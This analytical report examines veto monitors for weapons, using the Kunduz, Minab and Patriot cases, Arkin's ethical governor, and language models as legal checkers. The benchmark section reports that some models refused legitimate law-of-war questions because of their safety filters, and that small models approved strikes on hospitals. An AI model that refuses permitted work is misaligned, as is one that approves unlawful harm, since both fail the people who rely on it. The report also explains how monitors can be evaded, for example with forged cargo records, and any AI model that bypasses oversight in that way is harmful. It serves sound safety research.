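A staff officer who checked the planned target hours earlier would have found nothing wrong, because the error arose during the mission. The monitor would therefore have had to take its coordinates from the weapon's aim just before firing. Those coordinates were evidently accurate enough by then, because the crew had read the hospital's position to Bagram.

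Eight miles out, the check would have been less dependable. With a position error of 300 metres, the aircraft could have reported an aim point well away from the hospital while the crew were looking straight at it. A wider margin around each site can make up for this, but it rules out attacks over a larger area. If the weapon is dangerous within 50 metres of its aim point, the monitor needs a margin of 70 metres for a position error of 20 metres, and 350 metres for an error of 300. The larger circle covers 25 times as much ground. It would still have permitted an attack on the intelligence headquarters 400 metres away, but with only 50 metres to spare.

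The list would also have had to be on board, but loading it needn't depend on a briefing. A list of 100,000 sites with ten corners each would be about 16 megabytes, so an aircraft or a small munition could store it permanently and update it whenever it had a connection. After the attack, the military began loading the no-strike database onto aircraft before take-off, according to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016). The release doesn't mention an automatic veto, so the crew may still have to look up the target.

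Designers must decide what the monitor does if the list is missing. Blocking every attack is the obvious choice for a drone searching for vehicles. That rule would have been hard to accept for the Kunduz gunship, which left early because soldiers were reportedly under fire, since the gunship might have arrived unable to help them. Storing the list permanently makes it unlikely to be missing, but designers must also decide what the monitor does if the list is out of date.

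The veto would also need to be hard to dismiss casually. The Kunduz crew's system had just directed them to an empty field, so they had reason to distrust coordinates and might have taken a veto for another such error. A message naming the MSF hospital would have been harder to ignore than a general warning. If an override had also required a second person at headquarters to look up the site and record a reason, somebody would probably have discovered the mistake.

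Another simple check would have blocked the attack without any list. The crew had the correct coordinates of the intended target, and the building they attacked was about 400 metres away. A monitor could have allowed fire only within 100 metres of the coordinates sent from the ground. This check works when a person has chosen a particular building. An autonomous weapon searching several square kilometres has no such coordinates to compare with its aim point, and would have to rely on the list.

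The Kunduz strike is the strongest case in this report for a simple monitor. The hospital was on the no-strike list, the headquarters had the coordinates of both the hospital and the target before the first shot, and comparing them required no judgement about what the building looked like. Even a program with a one-in-ten chance of containing a fault would probably have saved the people in the hospital.

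### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The strike is the best-documented recent case of a lethal attack based on old target data.

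The school stood beside an Iranian naval base and had once been part of it. The New York Times (2026) reported a military investigation's preliminary finding that officers at Central Command had produced the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had labelled the building a military target. Satellite images showed that a fence separating the building from the base was built between 2013 and 2016. They also showed new public entrances, a painted sports field and pink and blue walls.

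An American analyst had noticed the changes by 2019. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting from September, adds that the analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Kaine (2026), a US senator, complained in a letter to the defence secretary that the military had kept revalidating the school as a target.

AI's role is less clear. In March, officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. According to the September reports, some staff relied too much on Maven, a battlefield intelligence system made by Palantir, because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent data. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. The Pentagon had still not published its review, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

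At Kunduz the crew aimed at the wrong building, but at Minab the missiles appear to have hit the building the planners had chosen. A veto based on the no-strike list could have prevented the Minab strike only if the school was on the list, and the published findings don't establish whether it was. There is reason to doubt that it was, because under the 2015 instruction analysts begin a no-strike list by searching the intelligence database for the codes of protected buildings. That search would have missed the school if its only record had a military code. The same outdated record could then have put the building on the target list and kept it off the no-strike list.

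This is a shared cause and belongs in M in the risk formula. Comparing two lists gives little protection when both come from the same database. A second list compiled from public maps and school registers would be more independent, and Kaine writes that public data clearly showed the building was a school. But public maps contain mistakes, and an enemy could mark an ammunition store as a school, so the monitor could intervene needlessly. That might be acceptable for a drone that can miss an attack without serious consequences.

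A monitor could also check the age of the data. Under the 2015 instruction, commands should not use imagery more than 90 days old to estimate harm to civilians, though a commander can extend this limit to 180 days. A program could enforce such a limit by comparing two dates. According to CNN's sources, the Pentagon's targeting software already contained alerts of roughly this kind, but officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

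Those alerts were advisory, and making them a veto would not be enough if the dates were misleading. If revalidating a target resets its date without anyone looking at a new image, a building that changed ten years ago can appear to have been checked last week. The monitor would need the date of the latest image that an analyst had examined.

A strict age limit on target data would also add to analysts' workload. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model suggested about 1,000 targets in Maven on the first day, although the Times describes its role as identifying points of interest rather than creating targets. If a tenth of 1,000 targets had old data, the limit would send 100 of them back to analysts on the busiest day of the war, and commanders would be under pressure to waive it.

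### Places and people that a list leaves out

Even a well-kept no-strike list has gaps. The core codes for an American list cover hospitals, schools and religious buildings but not ordinary homes. Homes are in the second category, and a command can add them. Without better guidance on where to look first, analysts start with the national capital and work down, leaving towns of fewer than 20,000 people until last. A clinic that opened in a village house last week will be missing from the list until someone reports it.

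The rules allow staff to add an unverified site to the no-strike list at once if it may be in danger. This is a sensible policy for a monitor because a mistaken entry prevents a legitimate attack, whereas a missing one can get people killed. It also gives the enemy an incentive to report false clinics, so somebody still has to verify the reported sites.

A listed school can lose its legal protection and become a lawful target if it is used to store weapons. So can a hospital used for military purposes, though normally only after a warning and a reasonable time to comply. The regional commander or a deputy usually has to approve removing a site from the list, and staff must record when and why they removed it. Forces may attack a site that is still listed only when intelligence confirms military use and the attack is urgent, or when troops are taking fire from it.

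An absolute veto would therefore block some lawful attacks. A veto that soldiers could waive in an emergency would be weakest in situations like Kunduz, where headquarters wrongly believed the ground force needed immediate protection. For an autonomous munition, it seems better to leave out the emergency override and let people attack sites on the no-strike list with other weapons if they must.

If a removed site shows no sign of returning to civilian use after 12 months, the instruction advises deleting its protected record and keeping only the military one. A school that reopened in the thirteenth month would then be in the database as a target until an analyst noticed that it was a school again.

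A list of fixed places protects people only while they are in or near those places. The outline of the Kunduz compound would have covered patients and staff running between its buildings. If the margin was 70 metres, the monitor would have allowed an attack on an ambulance once it was more than 70 metres outside the compound.

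## Arkin's ethical governor and the attempt to encode the laws of war

A no-strike list covers only places, so a monitor that enforced the laws of war more fully would also need rules about people and their conduct. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to build such a monitor in a three-year project for the US Army. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) describes the aim as an artificial "conscience" for a military robot. The main part of this conscience is the ethical governor, a program that reviews every lethal action the robot proposes and suppresses those its rules forbid.

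### A second opinion before firing

The governor sits between the software that controls the robot's behaviour and the hardware that carries out its actions. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, call it a "bolt-on component" and name it after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. The control software is the complex channel, and the governor is its monitor. In the safe state, the robot holds fire and continues its mission.

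If the control software proposes a lethal response ρ that the rules forbid, the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or with the null response ø, in which the robot does not fire. It also reports which rule stopped the attack, so that the planning software or the operator can change the plan.

The governor has two kinds of rules. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders about when its members may use weapons. Obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys, come only from the rules of engagement. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does, so it holds fire by default. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan explain in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that permission alone is inadequate, because they want people to have approved the specific reason for every attack.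 The robot will miss an attack if the rules omit an obligation, but it may carry out an unlawful one if they omit a prohibition.

Each rule has a plain-language description for the operator and a logical form for the computer. The rule that protects cultural property is

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark.

"Discriminated" here means the robot has identified the target as an enemy. The prohibition applies if both statements are true. A separate component produces the statements from the robot's sensors, its maps and any outside intelligence, and recalculates them each time the control software proposes an action.

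The governor then makes its checks in a fixed order:

1. People have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there is a military need for the attack.
2. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Its perception software gives each target a class, such as combatant, and a certainty λ, which has to reach a threshold τ that people choose before the mission.
3. No prohibition applies.
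4. At least one obligation applies.
5. The robot can attack in a way that keeps the expected harm to civilians acceptably low.

The robot holds fire if any check fails. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor reclassifies it as a non-combatant and notifies friendly troops so they can take the target prisoner.

The fifth check searches for an acceptable combination of weapon and release position. The program starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and goes through the positions from which the robot could release it. It discards any position that would violate a prohibition, estimates the casualties and damage to buildings for the rest, and keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is too high for the target's importance, the program tries the next most effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot holds fire. In the prototype, a target's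 importance ran from 1 to 5. Level 1 allowed no collateral damage, level 2 a low amount, levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and level 5 a high amount. The researchers made up these limits for the demonstration.

### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin's laboratory tested the governor in MissionLab, a robot simulator. A simulated drone flew a set route with orders to attack enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two "kill zones". The control software proposed an attack on every enemy it identified, so only the governor could prevent an attack.

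In one scenario, loosely based on a 2006 incident in which the American military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The control software proposes an attack, and the governor receives four statements: the target is an identified enemy, it is a group of soldiers, it is inside a kill zone, and it is near a cultural landmark. The governor retrieves the active rules. The prohibition on attacks outside the kill zones does not apply, but the cultural-property rule does, because both of its statements are true. The governor therefore suppresses the attack without checking obligations or weapons, and reports the cultural-property rule as the reason.

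A second scenario reaches the later checks. A convoy has stopped with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy, and one obligation requires the drone to engage enemy convoys. The target's importance is 2, so the governor can accept only low collateral damage. The drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two guided bombs. The search starts with a bomb, rejects the positions from which it would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and finds a position that spares both. The bomb may still kill the people in the taxi, but the governor counts this as low collateral damage and permits the attack.

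The search never compares the bomb with a missile, because it stops at the first weapon that passes. The prototype gave the bomb a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and assumed it could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away. Each Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance and a radius of 20 feet. If the missiles' chances were independent, firing all four would destroy the convoy about 59 per cent of the time and would probably spare the taxi. Arkin and colleagues wanted the governor to follow the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires attackers to make a real effort to reduce civilian deaths. Some commanders would still choose the bomb, but a search that skips a much less destructive weapon arguably falls short of that principle, even if the program runs as specified.

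The simulator supplied nearly all the facts. It labelled the soldiers and the convoy as enemies and gave the positions of the buildings and the taxi. The researchers invented the weapon data. The demonstrations therefore tested whether the rules produced the intended result when their inputs were correct. A check against a no-strike list would have been enough to stop the cemetery attack, since the cemetery's location was known.

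### Overruling the governor

Arkin and colleagues think "it may be wise to omit" any way to make the robot fire when the governor has forbidden it. If designers include one, two people should have to authorise its use separately, ideally the operator and a superior. The operator would first see each rule that the attack might violate, and the system would then notify military lawyers and international authorities. Cancelling an attack that the governor has allowed would take only one person and no explanation.

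The published logic has a weakness that Arkin and colleagues do not discuss. The logic combines the governor's decision and the operator's override with an "exclusive or", so an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the governor has permitted an attack and the operator overrides it to stop the robot from firing. An ambulance then arrives, and the governor changes its decision to "do not fire". If the override is still active, it reverses that decision and the robot may fire.

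The rule about two people would prevent this only if the system applied it again whenever the governor's decision changed. Separate signals would be safer:

may fire = (governor permits OR two people release) AND NOT operator stops.

With this formula, a stop signal always prevents firing. The fault is easy to miss in a table of four cases that all look correct, but a formal proof would expose it if engineers specified that a stop command must never lead to an attack.

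### What a proof could cover

The rule evaluation is small enough to verify. If the rules use 20 yes-or-no statements, there are 2^20, or about a million, possible combinations, and a computer can check that the governor suppresses the attack in every forbidden one. The prototype used a general-purpose logic interpreter, which is harder to verify, but engineers could replace it with something simpler. The remaining parts of the governor depend on information that is much harder to verify:

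| Part of the decision | Source of the information | What a proof could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Applying the rules | Statements about the target | Forbidden combinations always stop the attack |
| Kill zones and protected sites | Position signal and map | The geometry is right, if the position and map are |
| Choosing a weapon | Weapon data and casualty estimates | The search selects the option its instructions specify |
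| Combatant or civilian | Perception software and intelligence | The rules use the label they receive |
| Surrendering or wounded | Perception of a person's behaviour | The rules use the label they receive |
| Expected civilian harm | Estimates of who is nearby | The arithmetic is right |
| Military necessity | A commander's judgement | The rules use the level the commander set |

A proof that the rule evaluator works correctly is little evidence that an attack is lawful. If the perception software labels a family's truck as military, a perfect rule evaluator will apply the rules for military trucks to it. The control software acts on the same label, so the mistake affects both.

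The certainty threshold helps only if the certainty figures are accurate, and their accuracy depends on the mix of military and civilian objects in the area. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of military trucks and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian trucks for military ones. In an area with 500 of each, it labels 450 military trucks and five civilian ones as military, so about one in 90 of those labels is wrong. In an area with ten military trucks and 990 civilian ones, it labels nine military trucks and about ten civilian ones as military, so more than half of those labels are wrong. A threshold that worked near the front line could therefore be dangerously low in a town behind it, where most trucks are civilian.

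Arkin and colleagues added a component that keeps a score they call guilt, though they make clear that the robot feels nothing. The score rises when an attack does more harm than the governor predicted or when people criticise the robot's conduct. As it rises, the robot loses access to its weapons, starting with the most destructive, until people have reviewed what happened. The score can't fall during a mission unless an operator intervenes.

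This is useful because it can reveal wrong engagements that satisfied every rule, which a record of vetoes cannot. But information about the harm has to reach the robot. If the robot still classifies the family's truck as military after the attack, and nobody on the ground corrects it, it counts the deaths as a success. The scoring formula can also add less guilt when a mission is important, so the same mistake would restrict the robot less when commanders most wanted to keep using it.

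### Arkin's case for robots that hold fire

Arkin does not expect robots to behave perfectly. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he compares them with human soldiers, who kill civilians out of revenge, fear, frustration and poor training. He cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which about 10 per cent reported mistreating civilians. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

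A robot need not feel anger, and commanders can accept losing one. A soldier who sees a figure with an indistinct object in the dark may shoot because waiting could be fatal, but a robot can wait to identify the object. It may also have sensors that work better than human eyes, and may combine reports from many places faster than a person could. Arkin thinks robots could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. This tendency may have contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

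Arkin would restrict the robots to narrow tasks, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers, guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone, or fighting in high-intensity war between states. A robot would need to follow the rules relevant to its task without having a soldier's general moral understanding. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin expects robots to outperform people under these conditions, though "not soon and not easily", and supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. He argues that if robots did outperform people, there might be a moral duty to use them.

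The argument about holding fire is persuasive when restraint leads to nothing worse than a missed attack or a lost robot, but it is weaker when soldiers or a ship's crew depend on the robot to protect them.

The comparison with soldiers is harder to make. The 10 per cent in the survey includes troops who had damaged property unnecessarily or hit or kicked a civilian, so it can't be compared with a robot's error rate as if it were a rate of unlawful killing. Anger also explains only some wrongful attacks. The crew at Kunduz attacked a hospital because they mistook it for another building, and a robot with poor perception could make the same kind of mistake. Even if researchers agreed on a human rate of, say, one wrong engagement in 1,000, a robot would need about 3,000 realistic trials without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower.

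A fair comparison between robots and soldiers would give the soldiers a monitor too. An automatic veto can protect a hospital from a human crew as well as from a robot, and Arkin and colleagues note that their system for advising operators might also work with remotely controlled robots. Some of the lives that Arkin hopes autonomous weapons will save might therefore be saved without them.

### Why distinction and proportionality resist encoding

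The legal principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. The main treaty on the subject defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to certain categories of combatant. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities, but lawyers disagree about what counts as direct participation. A farmer who carries ammunition to a machine-gun crew has probably lost that protection, while a farmer who carries a rifle to guard sheep has not. Whether a civilian is protected depends on what they are doing and why, and can change within minutes.

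Two lawyers raise this problem in Park's *Ronald C. Arkin*, which summarizes Arkin's book on the governor. Sarah Knuckey considers Arkin's hopes of programming the law too optimistic after a decade of heated debate about the law's core concepts. Philip Alston finds the idea of reducing the law to formulae "far more problematic than Arkin's work would suggest". Both still regard the book as pioneering.

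One could reply that a weapon doesn't need a complete definition of a combatant, only a condition that is sufficient for a lawful attack and a commander who uses the weapon only where it can recognise that condition. A warship of a known enemy class, for example, is nearly always a lawful target. This reply works well for tanks, warships and military radars, which civilians rarely own, but much less well for people and trucks, and even a tank's crew can surrender. It also covers only the target itself, while harm to civilians nearby falls under the principle of proportionality.

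Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The two have no common unit. The governor's limits on collateral damage reduce the judgement to a small table, but someone still has to decide what counts as low damage and which targets deserve a 5. Defenders of encoding can point out that military staffs already estimate civilian harm by standard procedures before a strike, and that it is better to set limits calmly in advance than under fire. But military advantage can change after launch. Destroying a bridge, for example, may be worth much less once an enemy column has crossed it. A weapon that still uses the value set before launch may carry out an attack that its commander would now cancel.

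Roboticists' criticism has focused on perception. Noel Sharkey, a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, has argued for years that robots can't reliably tell civilians from combatants and that no available definition of a civilian can be turned into code. Arkin largely accepts the point about perception. His team assumes that accurate target identification will become possible but concedes that it is "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". Vision models have improved greatly since then, but a camera image still can't directly show whether someone is a combatant.

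The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a different objection in an article on "killer robots", arguing that somebody must be responsible for a war crime and that it would be unfair to blame a commander for what a fully autonomous weapon chose to do. Arkin and colleagues reply with a "responsibility advisor". Before a mission, the operator reads and accepts the obligations one at a time, then any prohibitions that have changed since training, and finally types a name to take responsibility. This makes clear who authorised the rules. But an operator can read a rule about convoys much more easily than predict which family cars the perception software will label as part of one, so the advisor answers Sparrow's objection better for errors in the rules than for errors in perception.

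Sparrow later accepted part of Arkin's argument, writing in *Robots and respect* that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged. He still thinks such weapons are wrong, because using them fails to respect the humanity of the enemy. If he is right, no monitor could solve this problem, because using the weapons would wrong the soldiers they killed even if they always identified their targets correctly.

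### Verified reasoners and protective emblems

Later researchers have made the reasoning in such systems more rigorous. Some use model checking, in which a computer checks every state that a formal model of a system can reach for violations of a stated requirement. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) reports that researchers have applied model checking to robots with a "consequence engine", a module that reasons about the results of the robot's possible actions. One naval design represents a mission as a graph of tasks, with a separate branch for an imminent ethical violation, so engineers can inspect what the vehicle will do in each case.

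*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes how to enforce written social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural rules. Engineers express the rules as an abstract state machine, which is a precise description of a system's possible states and the steps between them. An enforcement program runs this model alongside the robot and steers the robot away from forbidden states. The neuro-symbolic governor for robot arms combines similar logical checks with a learned estimate of ethical risk. Proofs can cover the logical checks in both systems, but the learned risk estimate has the same limits as any other learned monitor.

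The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott have proposed a much more limited monitor, which they call "minimally just" AI. It would only block attacks on things that the law clearly protects, such as people who are surrendering, or a vehicle or building marked with a red cross or red crescent. It would not try to decide whether an attack was lawful overall. This avoids most of the problem of encoding the law, since the rule for a protective emblem is simply not to fire on anything that displays it.

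The emblem detector would still be a learned model, so it would miss some emblems. A painted cross that is obvious in daylight may not show up on an infrared camera at night, and dust or a bad viewing angle can hide it. But a detector that can only veto attacks can't cause one by missing an emblem, because the attack would have gone ahead without the detector. Even a mediocre detector could therefore save lives if it gave few false alarms.

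The benefit of an emblem detector depends mostly on how many wrong engagements involve a visible emblem. Family trucks and most homes and schools don't have one. If ten in every 100 wrong engagements involve an emblem, and the detector finds 90 per cent of those, it prevents nine and leaves 91.

An enemy could paint red crosses on its ammunition trucks. The law forbids this, but a weapon with an absolute veto on firing at the emblem would still have to spare the trucks. Commanders might then switch the detector off, which would leave real ambulances unprotected too. A better design would hold fire and refer the target to a person, who could look for other evidence and use a different weapon if the emblem proved false. The delay would do little harm if the trucks were only passing, but much more if they were supplying an attack.

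### Measuring ethical performance

DARPA (2024) has awarded seven research contracts under a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). According to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page, the programme aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a future use of autonomy is and how ready a system is to perform in it. Measuring difficulty separately is sensible, because a system that scores well on easy cases, such as tanks in an empty desert, may still perform badly in a crowded town.

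A benchmark could help establish where a weapon satisfies Arkin's condition that missions be narrow, within the usual limits of testing. But if developers train the weapon against the benchmark, its score may improve more than its performance in real missions.

### Language models as legal checkers

Large language models can read treaties and orders directly, so they might remove the need to turn the law into formulae. A model could review proposed attacks and veto any that appeared unlawful. Researchers have recently measured several of the abilities this would require, but not the complete task.

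*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models' knowledge of the rules with 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and American military ethics regulations. Average accuracy ranged from 81 to 95 per cent, which is good but far below the reliability of a simple monitor. The questions were also easier than real decisions, because each question gave the relevant facts and a few answers to choose from. Some had nothing to do with targeting, such as a published example about a general's financial disclosure form.

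Some models also refused legitimate questions, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their safety filters. Such a model would intervene needlessly if used as a monitor.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, in which nine models recommended military actions in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with complications such as human shields and military targets beside protected buildings. The best model complied with the law in 92 per cent of cases where a legal constraint applied, and the worst in 31 per cent. *WARBENCH* also measured how often each model mentioned the constraints that applied, which is closer to a checker's job. Even the best score on this measure was only about 90 per cent. Models usually complied with the constraints they identified, and most violations came from failing to identify one.

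Model size made a large difference. The three small models, which could run on a laptop, complied between 31 and 39 per cent of the time and often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protected them. A munition with a jammed radio link could not reach a large model in a data centre, so it would need a small one on board. Li and colleagues ran these tests in January and February 2026, and newer models may well do better.

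The scores also depend on three of the tested models, which judged legal compliance by majority vote using checklists written by military lawyers. The checklists make this more reasonable than asking a model for its general opinion, but if the judges overlook the same legal problems as the models they assess, the results could look better than they are.

Models do better when a request is openly unlawful. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that researchers at the Luxembourg Tech School sent eight models 322 requests designed to elicit violations, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of the requests, and the best refused over 98 per cent. But commanders who make honest mistakes do not send such requests. The order that led to the Kunduz attack described a building held by the Taliban, and a model that read only the order would have had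 no reason to refuse it.

The choice of model matters too. In simulated conflicts described in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Gemini 2.5 chose purely civilian targets about a quarter as often as Llama 3.1, though the plausible range was wide, from 9 to 74 per cent of Llama's rate. If the targeting software and the legal checker used closely related models, they might miss the same violations.

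A language model can be a useful checker despite these error rates if it can only add vetoes and does not replace the simpler monitors. If it caught 90 per cent of the unlawful orders that the other checks had missed, it would reduce the harm from those orders roughly tenfold. But like other learned monitors, it would have to be retested with each version of the targeting software, and it could judge only the facts it received.

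In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) reverse the arrangement by treating the language model as the complex channel and putting a rule-based monitor between it and the systems it can use. The model plans medical evacuations, and the monitor checks each action against rules about places, the order and timing of events, and the content of written messages.

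In the main example, the model makes four requests that each look acceptable. It asks for an aircraft to fly under a protective medical marking, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and then sends the aircraft across. The amended list still has "cargo" in the usual field, but its free-text description mentions ammunition. Carrying ammunition under the medical marking misuses the emblem. A monitor can detect this only if it keeps a record of the marking, has the aircraft's route and can interpret the description.

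In simulation, the monitor stopped every attempted violation and raised no false alarms when it combined all three kinds of check. With only one or two kinds, it missed a substantial share of the violations. In a separate test, a planner that had no information about the rules reached a forbidden state in most missions without the monitor and in none with it. After about four in five refusals, the planner found a lawful way to finish the mission.

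These results are much better than those for language models that judge legality alone, partly because the rules are narrower and the relevant facts are in records that the monitor can read. Kekatos and colleagues also leave out the hardest legal question in their example, which is whether the misuse amounts to perfidy, the war crime of betraying an enemy's trust in legal protection. Perfidy depends on intent, which their monitor cannot establish, so it refuses the flight based on the observable facts. The records can still be forged, so the monitor will let the aircraft cross if someone loads ammunition and writes "bandages" in the description.

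## Patriot shootdowns in 2003 and errors inside the permitted limits

A monitor like the ethical governor must rely on the label that other software gives a target. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system twice labelled a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile. Patriot crews shot down both aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed all three incidents, and a Royal Air Force (RAF) board of inquiry investigated the loss of the Tornado.

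### How aircraft came to look like missiles

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. In Iraq, the batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles, which climb under rocket power and then fall towards their target. They were not generally assigned to shoot at aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The battery's computer classified each object on the radar by comparing its flight with written criteria.

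The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the RAF board's findings. On the night of 22 March 2003, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, its flight met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the Patriot battery's screen showed one coming straight at the battery's crew. Their equipment challenged the aircraft electronically and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet.

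The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The crew had followed their rules of engagement, but the board found that those rules did too little to protect a friendly aircraft once the computer had misclassified it.

The F/A-18 was lost on 2 April near Karbala, about 50 miles south of Baghdad, CBS News reported. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, had named Patriot missiles as a main concern in his last email home (UPI, 2003). This time the computers apparently classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that operators at two batteries made the mistake. Agreement between two batteries is weak evidence that a classification is correct when both use the same kind of radar and software,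 because their errors may not be independent. The failure rates of two complex channels can't simply be multiplied for the same reason.

The US military took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18 shootdown. The published summary did not explain the misidentification, but it did establish that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, as *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado had followed their procedures, so better discipline alone would not have prevented both losses.

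Fox News reports that a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an F-16, which attacked a radar in response. The pilot mistakenly believed the battery was an enemy air-defence system.

Patriot's software tracked and classified objects, and in automatic mode it could launch missiles unless an operator stopped it. The crew that shot down the Tornado made the launch decision itself, but the Defense Science Board called the general operating protocol "largely automatic" and found that crews had learned to trust the software. Automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, when people might not have time to assess each target. But over 30 days in Iraq, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

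With about 60 batteries deployed, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very rare error was likely to cause a shootdown eventually. Only about one sortie in 20,500 ended with a Patriot shooting down a friendly aircraft, but the two aircraft shot down made up 18 per cent of the eleven targets attacked. The other nine were missiles. As in the earlier example of military and civilian trucks, the error rate among attacks depended heavily on how many friendly objects were in the area.

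### Written rules and learned models

Patriot's classifier used written rules rather than learning from examples, so its error rate can't be used to estimate a learned model's. The incidents are still relevant to learned targeting because a monitor has to handle wrong proposals from either kind of software. A model trained on anti-radiation missiles from around the world could make the same mistake when it encountered many returning friendly jets.

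Investigators would find that mistake harder to explain in a learned model, because it has no written criteria to examine. With Patriot, the RAF board could examine the criteria and judge them too broad.

The Tornado's loss also shows that applying a simple rule correctly does not guarantee safety. Patriot's criteria used measured flight characteristics, and the public findings contain no evidence that the computer misapplied them. A proof that it applied them correctly would not have saved the crew, because the criteria had poor fidelity, meaning that satisfying them was not good evidence that an object was a missile.

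### Five monitors for the Tornado

The table lists five checks that a separate device could have run on each launch before the battery could fire, and the likely result of each on the night the Tornado was shot down.

| Check | Would it have stopped the shot? | Independent information needed | Was it available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic limit | No | Position of the target | Yes |
| Speed and altitude | Probably, with narrow limits | Flight data and knowledge of Iraq's missiles | Apparently, but the software used broader criteria |
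| Friendly-return corridor | Probably | Return routes, speeds and heights | Apparently not to the battery |
| IFF reply | Yes, if the aircraft had replied | Working transponder and matching codes | No |
| Human veto | No, as events showed | A wider picture of the airspace | No |

A battery's permitted area has to include the airspace that missiles would cross to reach it. The Tornado was returning from Iraq through that airspace, so a geographic limit would have allowed the shot even if the program had been perfect and the position accurate.

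A speed-and-altitude check could have been almost as simple. Patriot's own criteria already covered the target's flight, so a second check would have helped only by using narrower limits. Limits based on Iraq's known missiles would probably have excluded a Tornado descending towards its base. But they might also have blocked a necessary shot if Iraq had a missile that the coalition didn't know about.

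This check would also have relied on the same radar as the classifier, so a false radar track would have made both wrong. This matters more for the F/A-18, where a false track is a plausible explanation because a jet normally flies very differently from a falling ballistic missile. Riggs asked in *Blue On Blue* (2004) whether chronic problems with the newly upgraded Patriot had contributed to that loss, but the public summary of the official investigation doesn't settle the question.

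A friendly-return corridor is a route that friendly aircraft follow home at set speeds and heights. The monitor would block a shot at anything in the corridor flying as instructed. The Tornado was following the published speed and height for a return to Ali Al Salem, so the monitor would probably have blocked the shot. But the published procedures did not account for where the Patriot batteries were, and the RAF board thought that better planning might have sent the aircraft another way.

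Pilots over Iraq already used "airborne highways" that the military had created to prevent collisions. A route protects an aircraft from a battery only if the battery's crew or software has the route too. After the war, the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors. But a corridor would also protect a missile that happened to fly along it at a permitted speed and height, and an enemy who discovered the route could exploit it.

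### Identification friend or foe

Identification friend or foe (IFF) was the check closest to what the Tornado needed. A battery sends a coded radio challenge, and a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically. If the reply is valid, the monitor blocks the shot. Comparing the reply with the expected code is simple enough that engineers could make a good case that the program doing it has no errors.

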